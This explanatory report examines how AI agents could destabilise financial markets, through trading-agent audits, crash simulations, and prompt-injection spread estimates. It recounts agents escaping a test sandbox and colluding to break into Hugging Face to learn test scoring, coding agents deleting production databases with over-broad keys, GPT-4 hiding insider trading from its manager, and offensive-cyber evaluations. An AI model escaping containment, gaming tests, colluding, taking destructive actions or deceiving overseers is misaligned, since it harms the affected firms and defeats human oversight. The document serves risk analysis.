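Wang and Saxena audited trading agents to find weaknesses before they cause losses. From 127 candidate papers, they chose 15 that describe a complete trading agent. One describes TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design, in which several LLMs play the analysts, traders and risk managers of an investment firm.

Two experts rated each design on nine measures. Four measures cover whether the agent can handle market stress by foreseeing a crash, reacting quickly, limiting its losses and recovering. The other five cover security, such as resistance to false news, hidden instructions and tampering with its memory. The experts gave no design full credit on any market stress measure, and they gave no credit in 39 of the 60 ratings. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. That wait can be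 long, since TradingAgents took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration.

A low rating means a paper does not describe a protection, so a working product may still have it. The ratings also involve judgment. When the researchers had an LLM rate the same designs, it disagreed with the experts 53% of the time.

The seven designs with public code have weaknesses beyond their missing loss and position limits. Wang and Saxena found two programs that run code written by the language model without isolating it from the rest of the computer, and four that store memories without checking them. One program, QuantAgent, lacks the risk-monitoring agent and stop-loss that its paper describes. Two others contain protective features that never run. Wang and Saxena compare this to the disused code behind Knight Capital's losses, but the danger is almost the reverse, because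 Knight's code ran when it should not have and an owner may be counting on these protections to run.

An LLM did much of the code review. Its three separate runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings, but it had already seen the experts' ratings, which may have influenced its own.

### What the missing protections could cost

To test how these gaps might affect prices, Wang and Saxena first recorded how three LLMs trade. They gave each model 108 market descriptions, three times each, and asked it to buy, sell or hold. After an unsourced headline about a regulator's investigation, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time.

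The models handled some real hoaxes better. GPT-5.6 Luna almost always held its shares when shown the false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House, and it usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold only 28% of the time when the tweet named Barack Obama, often because it recognised the hoax, but 96% of the time when the researchers replaced his name with "the President". A model may therefore look more careful than it is when tested on hoaxes it recognises.

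The researchers then put agents with these habits into a simulated market for one company's stock. Each agent held $30,000 of the stock and made a decision every four minutes. A false headline made the price fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% of runs with 200. The 200 agents held $6 million of stock in total, but a $12 million sale spread over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6% in the same market. The agents lowered the price more because each sold its whole position in one order and all of them sold within a few minutes.

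The result for 200 agents depends heavily on the assumptions. It disappeared when the researchers doubled the number of bargain hunters, let the headline reach only half the agents, or kept liquidity from shrinking as prices became more volatile. With each of those changes, 400 agents still crashed the market in every run. When the researchers varied how often the agents made decisions, which is more realistic, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97%.

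Even without false news, a large sale that lowered the price by 9.2% on its own lowered it by 17.3% when 400 DeepSeek agents joined in. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna did not deepen the drop, because that model did not trade on price changes alone.

In the simulation, two simple rules outside the language model together kept 400 agents from causing or deepening a crash. One froze new orders after an unusually fast fall in the price, and the other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. When a stop-loss instead sold an agent's shares at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales triggered the next. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large companies' shares never started in 300 runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 agents, because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and that average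 was falling too.

### When one compromised agent could affect others

Wang and Saxena also estimated when a malicious instruction could spread from agent to agent, borrowing a formula from the study of epidemics:

R = k × p

Here k is the number of agents that read each message, and p is the chance that a reader both obeys the instruction and passes it on. If R is above 1, each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average, and the instruction can keep spreading. The researchers took p from published tests of attacks on AI models:

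| Model | Success rate of attack | Readers needed for R above 1 | Chance of an outbreak with 10 readers | With 20 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 10 | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 4 | 95% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 4 | 97% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.4, against attacks that adapt | 63.3% | 2 | over 99% | over 99% |

These estimates are probably too high for the models listed, because the tests measured only whether a model obeyed an instruction, not whether it passed the instruction on. If only half of the successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 spread further, the number of readers needed rises from 10 to 19. The formula also treats each attempt as independent and describes only the early stage of an outbreak. TradingAgents now defaults to GPT-6 Sol, a newer model that is not in the table.

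Whether a compromise that spreads among agents would move a market depends on how much money those agents control and whether they trade in the same direction. Harm can also spread without more agents being compromised. If one compromised agent's sales push a price down, agents that are working normally may sell in response. Wang and Saxena found no study that measures how far a compromised LLM agent can move a market in which other LLM agents trade.

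### Why the effect on prices is hard to measure

Economists can already measure whether traders act alike. One measure, by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, shows whether the traders in a particular share are on the same side more often than chance would explain. Suppose half of all agents' trades are normally purchases, but 16 of the 20 agents trading one share today are buying it. That is 80%, or 30 percentage points above normal. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points among 20 independent traders, so the measure is about 21 points. It is usually called a herding measure, but it cannot distinguish herding from correlated behaviour.

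Ren and colleagues found no study that applies this measure, or a simpler comparison of agents' holdings, to live trading by agents. Contests such as Alpha Arena would be a practical place to start because their trades appear on public ledgers. Researchers would still learn little from these contests about brokerage accounts, where they need to know which orders came from agents and which model each agent used.

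Suppose a share falls 8% in four minutes while thousands of small accounts sell. The AI agents running some of those accounts may have acted on a false headline, reacted to the falling price, or followed their owners' instructions to sell, and their orders would look similar in all three cases. Investigators of the 2010 Flash Crash could identify high-frequency traders from the speed and pattern of their trading, but an agent that trades every few minutes may look much like a person trading on a phone.

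Telling these explanations apart requires records of each decision. Ren and colleagues list five things to record: the information the agent received and when, its stated reasoning, the purpose and authorisation of the order, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete study they reviewed recorded only three. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for these records because it may be false. In one experiment, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and usually hid the real reason from its manager. Rerunning the decision may not reveal the cause either, since leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time.

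The law also leaves gaps in record-keeping. US brokers must keep their books in a form that nobody can secretly alter, but the rules do not settle whether an agent's prompts and memories count as part of those books. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but its list of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading. When a customer connects an outside agent to a broker, the broker may see only the orders, while the customer or the company that runs the model has the evidence of why the agent placed them.

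The Lobstar Wilde transfer was unusually easy to investigate because the ledger was public and the agent's owner, Pash, published an explanation. But the ledger records only that the tokens moved. The evidence that a memory failure caused the transfer, rather than a decimal error or a stunt, comes from Pash.

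## How markets reacted when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents placed no trades, and no stock exchange is known to have depended on the systems they entered. The incident could therefore affect share prices mainly by changing what investors expected AI companies to earn. There is no clear sign that it moved prices. The S&P 500 fell 0.1% on the first full trading day after OpenAI took responsibility, and the larger moves in individual technology shares had other plausible causes.

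### What happened and when investors learned of it

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can attack software. It had weakened the models' usual refusals to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). The models found a way out of what was supposed to be an isolated environment, onto the internet and then into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for information that would help them cheat on the test.

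Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several of the company's credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and it did not know which AI model had been used in the attack.

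OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were behind the break-in. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) is timestamped 3:45 p.m. in New York, 15 minutes before the stock market closed, so 22 July was the first full day on which investors could react.

Other details took weeks to come out. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that the models had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog, which has since fixed the flaw, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI gave a technical reconstruction at Black Hat, a security conference, in early August. It published its full report on 26 August, and a separate review appeared the same day, as Forlini (2026) reported.

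Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out that review. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove non-public information from their text. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks. The reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had first said they were looking for the solutions.

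The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the figure of 700 with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. But OpenAI had spoken of models, and a single model can run hundreds of agents at once. Hugging Face had also described a "swarm" that carried out tens of thousands of actions. An attentive investor could have known in July that the attack was large, but not that hundreds of agents had organised it among themselves.

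### Which shares could have reacted

OpenAI and Hugging Face were privately held, so neither had a share price that could fall on the news. An event study therefore needs a proxy, meaning a listed stock whose price should move with the unlisted company's value.

Microsoft is the obvious proxy for OpenAI because it owns a large stake in the company and sells access to its models. Nvidia had invested in both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Oracle and CoreWeave rent computing power to OpenAI and would suffer if OpenAI grew more slowly. Security companies might gain, because frightened customers buy more protection. One of them, CrowdStrike, was also an outside adviser on OpenAI's investigation. A technology index would show any broader loss of confidence in AI.

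All of these proxies are insensitive to changes in OpenAI's value. Suppose a stake in OpenAI makes up 5% of a company's market value. If the incident cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the company's shares should fall by only 0.5%, which is less than many shares move on a day without news. An event study of Microsoft could therefore miss a large loss for OpenAI's owners.

### Prices from 20 to 28 July

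The S&P 500 closed at about 7,440 on 20 July and rose 0.9% the next day. The table lists later closes, including the one on 29 July, the first full trading day after OpenAI named JFrog's product.

| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 7,509.20 | 25,837.20 | Strong export figures from Taiwan and South Korea; chip shares jump |
| 22 July | 7,498.96 | 25,690.90 | Wait for Alphabet's and Tesla's results; new US tariffs; oil up about 3% |
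| 28 July | 7,428.78 | 24,897.92 | Federal Reserve decision due the next day |
| 29 July | 7,316.15 | 24,463.95 | Oil up about 7%; chip shares fall; interest rates unchanged |

The figures for 22 July come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as market awaits key earnings* (2026). Those for 29 July come from KRMG's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 7/29/2026* (2026) and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). The closes for 21 and 28 July were calculated by subtracting the next day's change in points from that day's close.

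Between the closes on 21 and 28 July, the S&P 500 lost 1.1% and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, lost 3.6%. Other news probably explains more of these losses than OpenAI's disclosure does. Less than a sixth of the Nasdaq's fall came on 22 July, when the disclosure was fresh. Alphabet and Tesla then published results that showed heavy spending on AI, which "spooked" investors, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends mixed as investors focus on tech earnings* (2026). Investors also worried that expensive oil would force the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates.

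Chip shares were already volatile before either company's disclosure. They had fallen on the last three trading days of the previous week, and were recovering when OpenAI made its disclosure. The falls seem to have begun the day before Hugging Face reported the attack. On the afternoon of 21 July, about an hour before Kahn and Forlini's report, ABC News' *AI stocks gather more strength, even as Brent oil's price nears $92* (2026) described AI shares lifting the market. The newsletter *Closing Look* (cappnotes, 2026) recorded gains that day of 8% for CoreWeave and 5% for Oracle. Most of the day's trading came before the report, so those gains are weak evidence of how investors reacted to it.

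On 22 July the possible proxies moved in different directions:

| Share or index | Connection | Change on 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Part-owner of OpenAI | −1.9% |
| Nvidia | Investor in OpenAI and Hugging Face | +2.3% |
| AMD | Supplies chips to OpenAI | +1.4% |
| CrowdStrike | Security company advising OpenAI | −1.4% |
| Alphabet | Rival AI developer | −1.5% |
| Meta | Rival AI developer | −2.6% |
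| Nasdaq 100 | Index of large, mostly technology companies | −0.5% |

Most of these figures are from Couto (2026), *US Stocks Close Lower Ahead of Big Tech Earnings*, and the CrowdStrike figure is from Schwab Network, a financial news channel.

Microsoft's fall is the best candidate for a reaction. For a rough estimate, assume that its shares normally move one for one with the S&P 500 and have no average gain of their own, so β is 1 and α is 0. The S&P 500 fell 0.14%, so the abnormal return is:

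AR = −1.9% − (0 + 1 × −0.14%) = −1.76%

If the standard deviation of Microsoft's abnormal returns is 1.5%, a gap at least this large in either direction occurs by chance on about one day in four. To be statistically significant at the usual threshold of one day in 20, the gap would have to be about 2.9%. In the earlier example of a company with 5% of its value in OpenAI, OpenAI's value would have to fall by nearly 60% to cause a gap that large.

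Microsoft's estimated abnormal return is also smaller, at −1.4%, when measured against the Nasdaq 100, which is a closer comparison. Microsoft did slightly better than Alphabet and Meta, which compete with OpenAI and fell by an average of 2.05%. Couto writes that software shares in general came under pressure before Alphabet's results.

Comparing Microsoft with its rivals could hide the incident's effect. If the incident had made investors expect strict regulation of every AI developer, Alphabet and Meta would have fallen for the same reason as Microsoft, and the comparison would subtract that shared loss. The chip makers' gains make this less likely, because investors who expected new rules to slow AI development would have had reason to sell Nvidia, which supplies the developers' chips.

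A researcher who checks enough shares will also find one that seems to have reacted. If ten unrelated shares each have a one-in-20 chance of an unusual move, there is a 40% chance that at least one will move unusually. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, fell nearly 7% on 22 July, but it had news of its own about a planned data centre.

Neither Xinhua nor The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq close lower as investors await technology earnings* (2026) mentions OpenAI or Hugging Face in its account of trading on 22 July. This is only weak evidence that the incident was not what traders were talking about, because journalists often have to guess why a market moved. Microsoft's shares were rising again by 27 July, when they gained 1.9%.

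### JFrog and the security companies

JFrog is a better test than Microsoft because it is a much smaller listed company and the flaw was in its own product. AI news had also hurt its shares before. They fell 24.94% in one day in February after Anthropic launched a tool that finds software flaws, according to Tech Newsday's *JFrog shares drop after Anthropic launches Claude Code Security* (2026).

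Any reaction in JFrog's shares in July is hard to isolate because the Nasdaq fell 1.7% on 29 July, the day after OpenAI named JFrog's product Artifactory. If JFrog's β were 1.2, meaning its shares tend to move 1.2% for each 1% move in the Nasdaq, they would probably have fallen about 2% that day even without news about the company. A convincing test would track the share price minute by minute from when OpenAI published its update.

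Any damage to JFrog did not last. Its revenue from July to September was 31% higher than a year earlier, and on 13 November its shares closed at $113.60, their highest close in 12 months (Equibles, 2026). The shares may still have fallen sharply in July and then recovered, but customers clearly did not desert the company. JFrog (2026) noted that the whole chain of events took 3 million hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, which would cost $6 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. JFrog has an interest in presenting the attack as difficult, but a shareholder could reasonably have found the figure reassuring.

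Shares in the security companies rose later, with CrowdStrike and its competitor Palo Alto Networks reaching record highs on 10 August, the Monday after the Black Hat conference. The week before, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies had argued that anxiety about AI would increase spending on security. Barchart, a market data site, linked Palo Alto's gains in August to a series of reports of misbehaving agents, including reports of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic inserted malicious code into software projects without being told to.

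If that link is right, agents' failures raised some share prices. The Next Web's *Cybersecurity stocks hit record highs, and one analyst target lasted a morning* is more cautious about the link, because the record highs came in a single session after analysts' comments, without new results or contracts. It also mentions a ransomware attack that criminals ran with an AI agent. Companies may buy more security because criminals use agents that work well, so a rise in security shares does not show that investors were reacting to agents escaping their owners' control.

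### Later disclosures

Market reactions to the next incidents are even harder to test. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Investors learned of the breach in September, so any market reaction would have come then, but they again had no OpenAI shares to sell. There is no known abnormal fall in the shares of companies used as proxies for OpenAI.

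On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, which is how reliably a model follows its makers' intentions. Here too there is no established price reaction. A fall in Microsoft's shares would have been hard to interpret, because investors might have been worried about what the model had done in the tests or might only have expected less revenue from a delayed product. They could also have taken the decision as good news, because OpenAI had found the problem before customers did.

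Amazon and Alphabet shares are the natural proxies for the market's reaction to Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October because both companies own large stakes in Anthropic. Microsoft shares are a poorer proxy. They were up 1.4% that day, at $530, according to Exa's *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT) Stock Price* (2026), but that price is from 10:10 a.m., 40 minutes after trading began. It isn't evidence of a reaction, and it would miss a reaction to anything published later in the day.

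### Why prices may have barely moved

The simplest explanation is that the incident did little harm to anyone's income. Hugging Face reported that the agents gained limited access to internal data and that its public products were not tampered with. OpenAI said on 28 July that the prototype was never meant for release, that no model planned for release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face, and that it had found nothing else as severe. OpenAI's new security controls slowed some research, but investors had little reason to expect lost sales. JFrog's later results also fit this explanation. If it is correct, shares should fall when a listed company loses customers or days of service because of an agent's failure, roughly in proportion to the loss.

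Investors may instead have thought less of OpenAI but had no direct way to act on it, because the company is private. In that case, the reaction should appear somewhere other than Microsoft's share price. A fall in the price of OpenAI's shares in private sales between investors after 21 July would be good evidence. Another sign would be higher borrowing costs for companies that depend heavily on OpenAI's business, if similar companies without that connection did not see the same increase. The share-price reaction to a similar disclosure by a publicly traded AI developer would be a more direct test than either.

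Investors may also have already allowed for such an event. CrowdStrike's shares rose 64% in May and Palo Alto's 57%, in a rally that Bloomberg Law's *AI Fuels $280 Billion Cybersecurity Rally as Earnings Test Looms* (2026) attributed to AI. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, and its disclosure gave investors three trading days to absorb the news that an agent was responsible. OpenAI's involvement was more of a surprise, and the company called the incident "unprecedented".

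Option prices would help to test this, because investors can buy options to protect themselves against a fall in a share. If investors were prepared, this protection should have been expensive for AI shares before the disclosures and no more expensive afterwards. The security companies' gains in August are weak evidence against the idea, because news that investors fully expect should not raise share prices again.

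Finally, investors may have misjudged the incident. One of the three independent reviewers, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. On 22 July nobody outside the investigation could have known how the agents had cooperated. If investors underestimated the risk because they lacked these details, companies that own or partner with AI developers should have lost market value when the details came out, at the Black Hat conference and again on 26 August. An event study of those dates would be more informative than another study of the July reaction.

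Even if share prices clearly did not move in August, the reviewer could still be right. The warning is about what more capable agents might do to society, while a share price reflects what one company is likely to earn. An investor could fully accept the warning and still keep Microsoft's shares, because the harm might be years away or fall mostly on other people.

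## Agents that disrupt systems many firms share

An AI agent could disturb financial markets without placing a trade if it disabled a system that many banks and brokers use, such as a cloud service or a supplier of market data. No agent is known to have done this. The best precedent is CrowdStrike's faulty software update, which crashed millions of computers in July 2024 and did not involve AI agents. CrowdStrike's own shares lost almost a quarter of their value in two trading days, but the failure hardly affected trading in general. Coding agents have caused much smaller failures. Deliberate attacks are the bigger worry, because agents became far better at breaking into company networks during 2026.

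### From an outage to a price

Financial firms buy much of their technology from the same suppliers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes how a fault, an attack or a precautionary shutdown at one supplier could affect several firms at once. In the worst case, disruption could spread through payments, trading, clearing (guaranteeing that both sides of a trade will honour it) and settlement (exchanging the shares for the money).

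If a cloud provider fails during trading hours, market makers that lose their price data or trading records are likely to stop quoting, because quoting on a guess could lose them a lot of money.

Small orders then start to move prices. For example, if ten market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares at $20.00, another 1,000 at $19.90, and so on down in ten-cent steps, an order to sell 10,000 shares goes through at $20.00. If eight of the ten are offline, only 2,000 shares sell at each price, and the last 2,000 sell at $19.60, 2% lower.

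Failed payments can lead to forced sales. Investors who trade futures or borrow to buy shares must put up cash as security, known as margin. If prices move against them, they receive a margin call, a demand for more cash that is often due the same day. Even a fund with plenty of money will miss the deadline if its bank cannot send payments. Its broker or clearing house may allow more time, or may sell the fund's holdings to protect itself. Those sales reach a market with few buyers, so they push prices down and cause margin calls for other investors.

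The most dangerous outage is probably a partial one, in which investors who need to sell can still trade but the usual buyers cannot. If an entire exchange fails, nobody can trade there and the price doesn't change until the exchange reopens. If sellers lose access along with buyers, fewer orders arrive.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, runs deep inside a computer's operating system to detect attacks. Just after midnight in New York on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers a routine update with a faulty file that made them crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had received it crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand.

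Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The harm was out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, which analyzes cloud outages for insurers, used a model to estimate that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. The estimate leaves out smaller companies and most of the rest of the world.

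CrowdStrike's shares fell about 11% that day and 13% on the next trading day, a combined loss of 23%. The S&P 500 rose slightly over the same two days, so market movements explain almost none of the loss. The reaction was far clearer than any in Microsoft's shares after the Hugging Face incident. CrowdStrike was publicly traded, its customers had visibly lost money, and it was clearly at fault. Investors would have had the same reasons to sell if an AI agent had written the faulty file.

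Trading was disrupted much less. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq opened as usual. The London Stock Exchange also kept trading, although the service that publishes company announcements had problems that morning. Some bank staff could not log in to their computers.

Markets may have been lucky in the type of fault and its timing. CrowdStrike's update crashed only Windows machines, while exchanges commonly run their core trading systems on Linux. US firms had more than nine hours before the stock market opened, and by then the company had explained that the cause was not an attack. A similar fault at 3 p.m., in software that market makers use to set their quotes, could have disturbed prices far more. The episode shows that millions of computers can fail without a market shock, but it was a weak test of whether markets could cope if trading systems failed.

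### Coding agents that deleted live systems

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the agent's task as routine. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent came across login details that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used a digital key it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the key allowed deletions.

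The volume held the recent backups as well as the live data, so one command deleted both. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Railway's design as well as the agent. The data were eventually recoverable. The Verge advised some caution about the details because part of the story comes from the agent's explanation.

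The failure had no obvious way to reach a market. PocketOS had no publicly traded shares, and its customers rented out cars.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to companies around the world, so a serious mistake there could matter to markets. One of its services failed in December 2025, and Amazon and the press disagree about why. The Financial Times, citing unnamed Amazon employees, blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* summarises that account, in which Kiro was working autonomously when it met a problem and decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

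Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI, according to a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon added that storage, databases and computing continued to work, that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and that the reported second outage was "entirely false". The company nevertheless introduced a mandatory second check before anyone gets access to live systems.

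Both explanations of the December outage could be true. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, and it could only do so because somebody had given it too much access. Amazon argued that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. That is a fair point about access controls, but it doesn't show that a person would have made the same choice. At PocketOS, too, an agent made a destructive decision and badly set permissions allowed it.

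The dispute matters little for markets, because the 13-hour outage affected a tool that charts cloud spending, which banks don't need in order to trade. Neither Amazon's shares nor any market is known to have reacted.

An earlier AWS failure, in October 2025, did affect investors. A fault in software that automatically updates network addresses disrupted core services in one of AWS's busiest regions for much of a day, and Coinbase and Robinhood customers had trouble using their accounts. Amazon did not attribute the fault to an AI agent. US share prices rose that day, even though the outage kept some investors from trading.

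### What agents can do in an attack

An agent that breaks into a bank for a criminal has done what its user wanted, so the attack is misuse rather than a failure of the agent. The Hugging Face break-in showed that agents can also attack a company without anyone telling them to. In either case, the damage to shared systems would depend on how capable the agent was.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this by giving agents access to simulated company networks and asking them to take control. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had built in a route for attackers to find.

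AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Its chief executive wrote that AISI had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

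| Model | Network | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Weakly defended | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The costs are tiny compared with the possible damage, but the tests do not show that these agents could bring down a bank. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

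A poor result on the test doesn't guarantee safety either. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it was one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Real systems often have simpler weaknesses. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

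Criminals' use of these tools seems to have grown during the autumn. In September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster and more cheaply. Its warning covered organisations in several sectors and did not describe any effect on financial markets.

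### Why Breeden puts cyber risk first

Breeden called cyber risk her most immediate concern in June 2026, after AISI's April results and before the much stronger ones in December. She argued that malicious use of agents materially increases the chance of an attack that harms financial stability. Attackers don't need investors' permission to use agents, whereas trading agents can move prices only after investors give them money to trade, which few professional firms have done.

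Breeden also doubted that AI developers could keep the most capable tools away from criminals for long. She cited an estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, an open model could match December's result between April and August 2027. But the estimate may not apply to such a large jump. AISI warned that its earlier measurements of the gap did not predict whether open models would repeat the more recent advances.

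In a Bank of England survey of market participants from the first half of 2026, 82% of respondents named a cyber-attack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system. They answered before developers announced the latest models.

There is good evidence that the same agents already help defenders. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate, according to the Bank of England. The security company Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 vulnerabilities, most of them found by AI models, in a monthly update that usually contains fewer than five. AISI used several models to search a test copy of its research platform and fixed several real faults within two weeks.

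After a possible flaw is found, though, someone must still check that it is real, write a fix, test it and install it without breaking anything else. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in freely available software, but had reported only 1,596 to the people who maintain it. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. Attackers can also study a published fix to learn what flaw it repairs, then target firms that have not installed it.

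Hurried repairs can also cause outages, and Breeden gave the CrowdStrike update as an example. Suppose one update in 10,000 causes a serious failure. A bank that installs 100 updates a month would have about a 1% chance of such a failure each month. If it had to install 2,000, the chance would rise to about 18%. Suppliers often combine many fixes in one update, so the real increase would be smaller. Still, the Bank of England expects more errors and a higher risk of disruption even if defenders stay ahead of attackers.

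### What keeps a failure local

A shared system's failure can directly disrupt only the firms that use it. PocketOS served one part of one industry, whereas a large cloud provider serves banks, brokers and their data suppliers. This dependence can be hard to see because two banks may buy price data from different suppliers that both rent computers from the same cloud provider. The Bank of England points out that firms create another shared dependence when they rely on a handful of AI companies to find and fix their security flaws.

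A backup helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. If 60% of a market's quotes come from firms that use one provider, and firms that supply half of those quotes can switch to a working backup, the market loses 30% of its quotes. If all the backups run on the same provider, it loses 60%. In 2024, a spare Windows computer was no use if it had received the same CrowdStrike update. PocketOS's recent backups were no use because they were on the volume that the agent deleted.

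Recovery time matters mainly in relation to market deadlines. An outage from midnight to 6 a.m. may affect no US share trades. One from 3 p.m. to 5 p.m. covers the last hour of trading, when many funds need to buy or sell, and perhaps the deadline for a margin call. Customers can also remain offline after the supplier has fixed the fault. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in little more than an hour, but about 3% of the affected computers were still offline six days later.

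Disruption caused by an agent could take longer to fix than the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. CrowdStrike's engineers knew which file to remove, and the file had not altered anyone's trading records. If an agent had spent hours inside a clearing house's systems, staff would have to find out what it had changed before they could trust the records. Banks might wait days to learn who owed money to whom, even if the computers were running within an hour.

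## Sell-offs set off by AI agents that worked

The biggest share-price falls that investors have blamed on AI agents happened because they expected the agents to work well. In early February 2026, software, data and legal-services shares dropped after Anthropic released plug-ins that let its agent do more kinds of office work. Later that month, an essay about agents replacing office workers helped push US shares down for a day. AI-related shares fell much further in Seoul in June and in New York in November. News reports attributed those falls to causes including interest rates, profit-taking and politics, and none mentioned the behaviour of an AI agent.

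### The fall in software and legal-data shares

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic announced 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks. Each plug-in adapted the agent to one kind of work, such as sales, marketing or data analysis. The legal one reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*.

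The steepest falls came on Tuesday 3 February. The table combines figures from Goodman, eWeek's *Anthropic’s Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares* (2026) and Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders*.

| Company | Main business | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|
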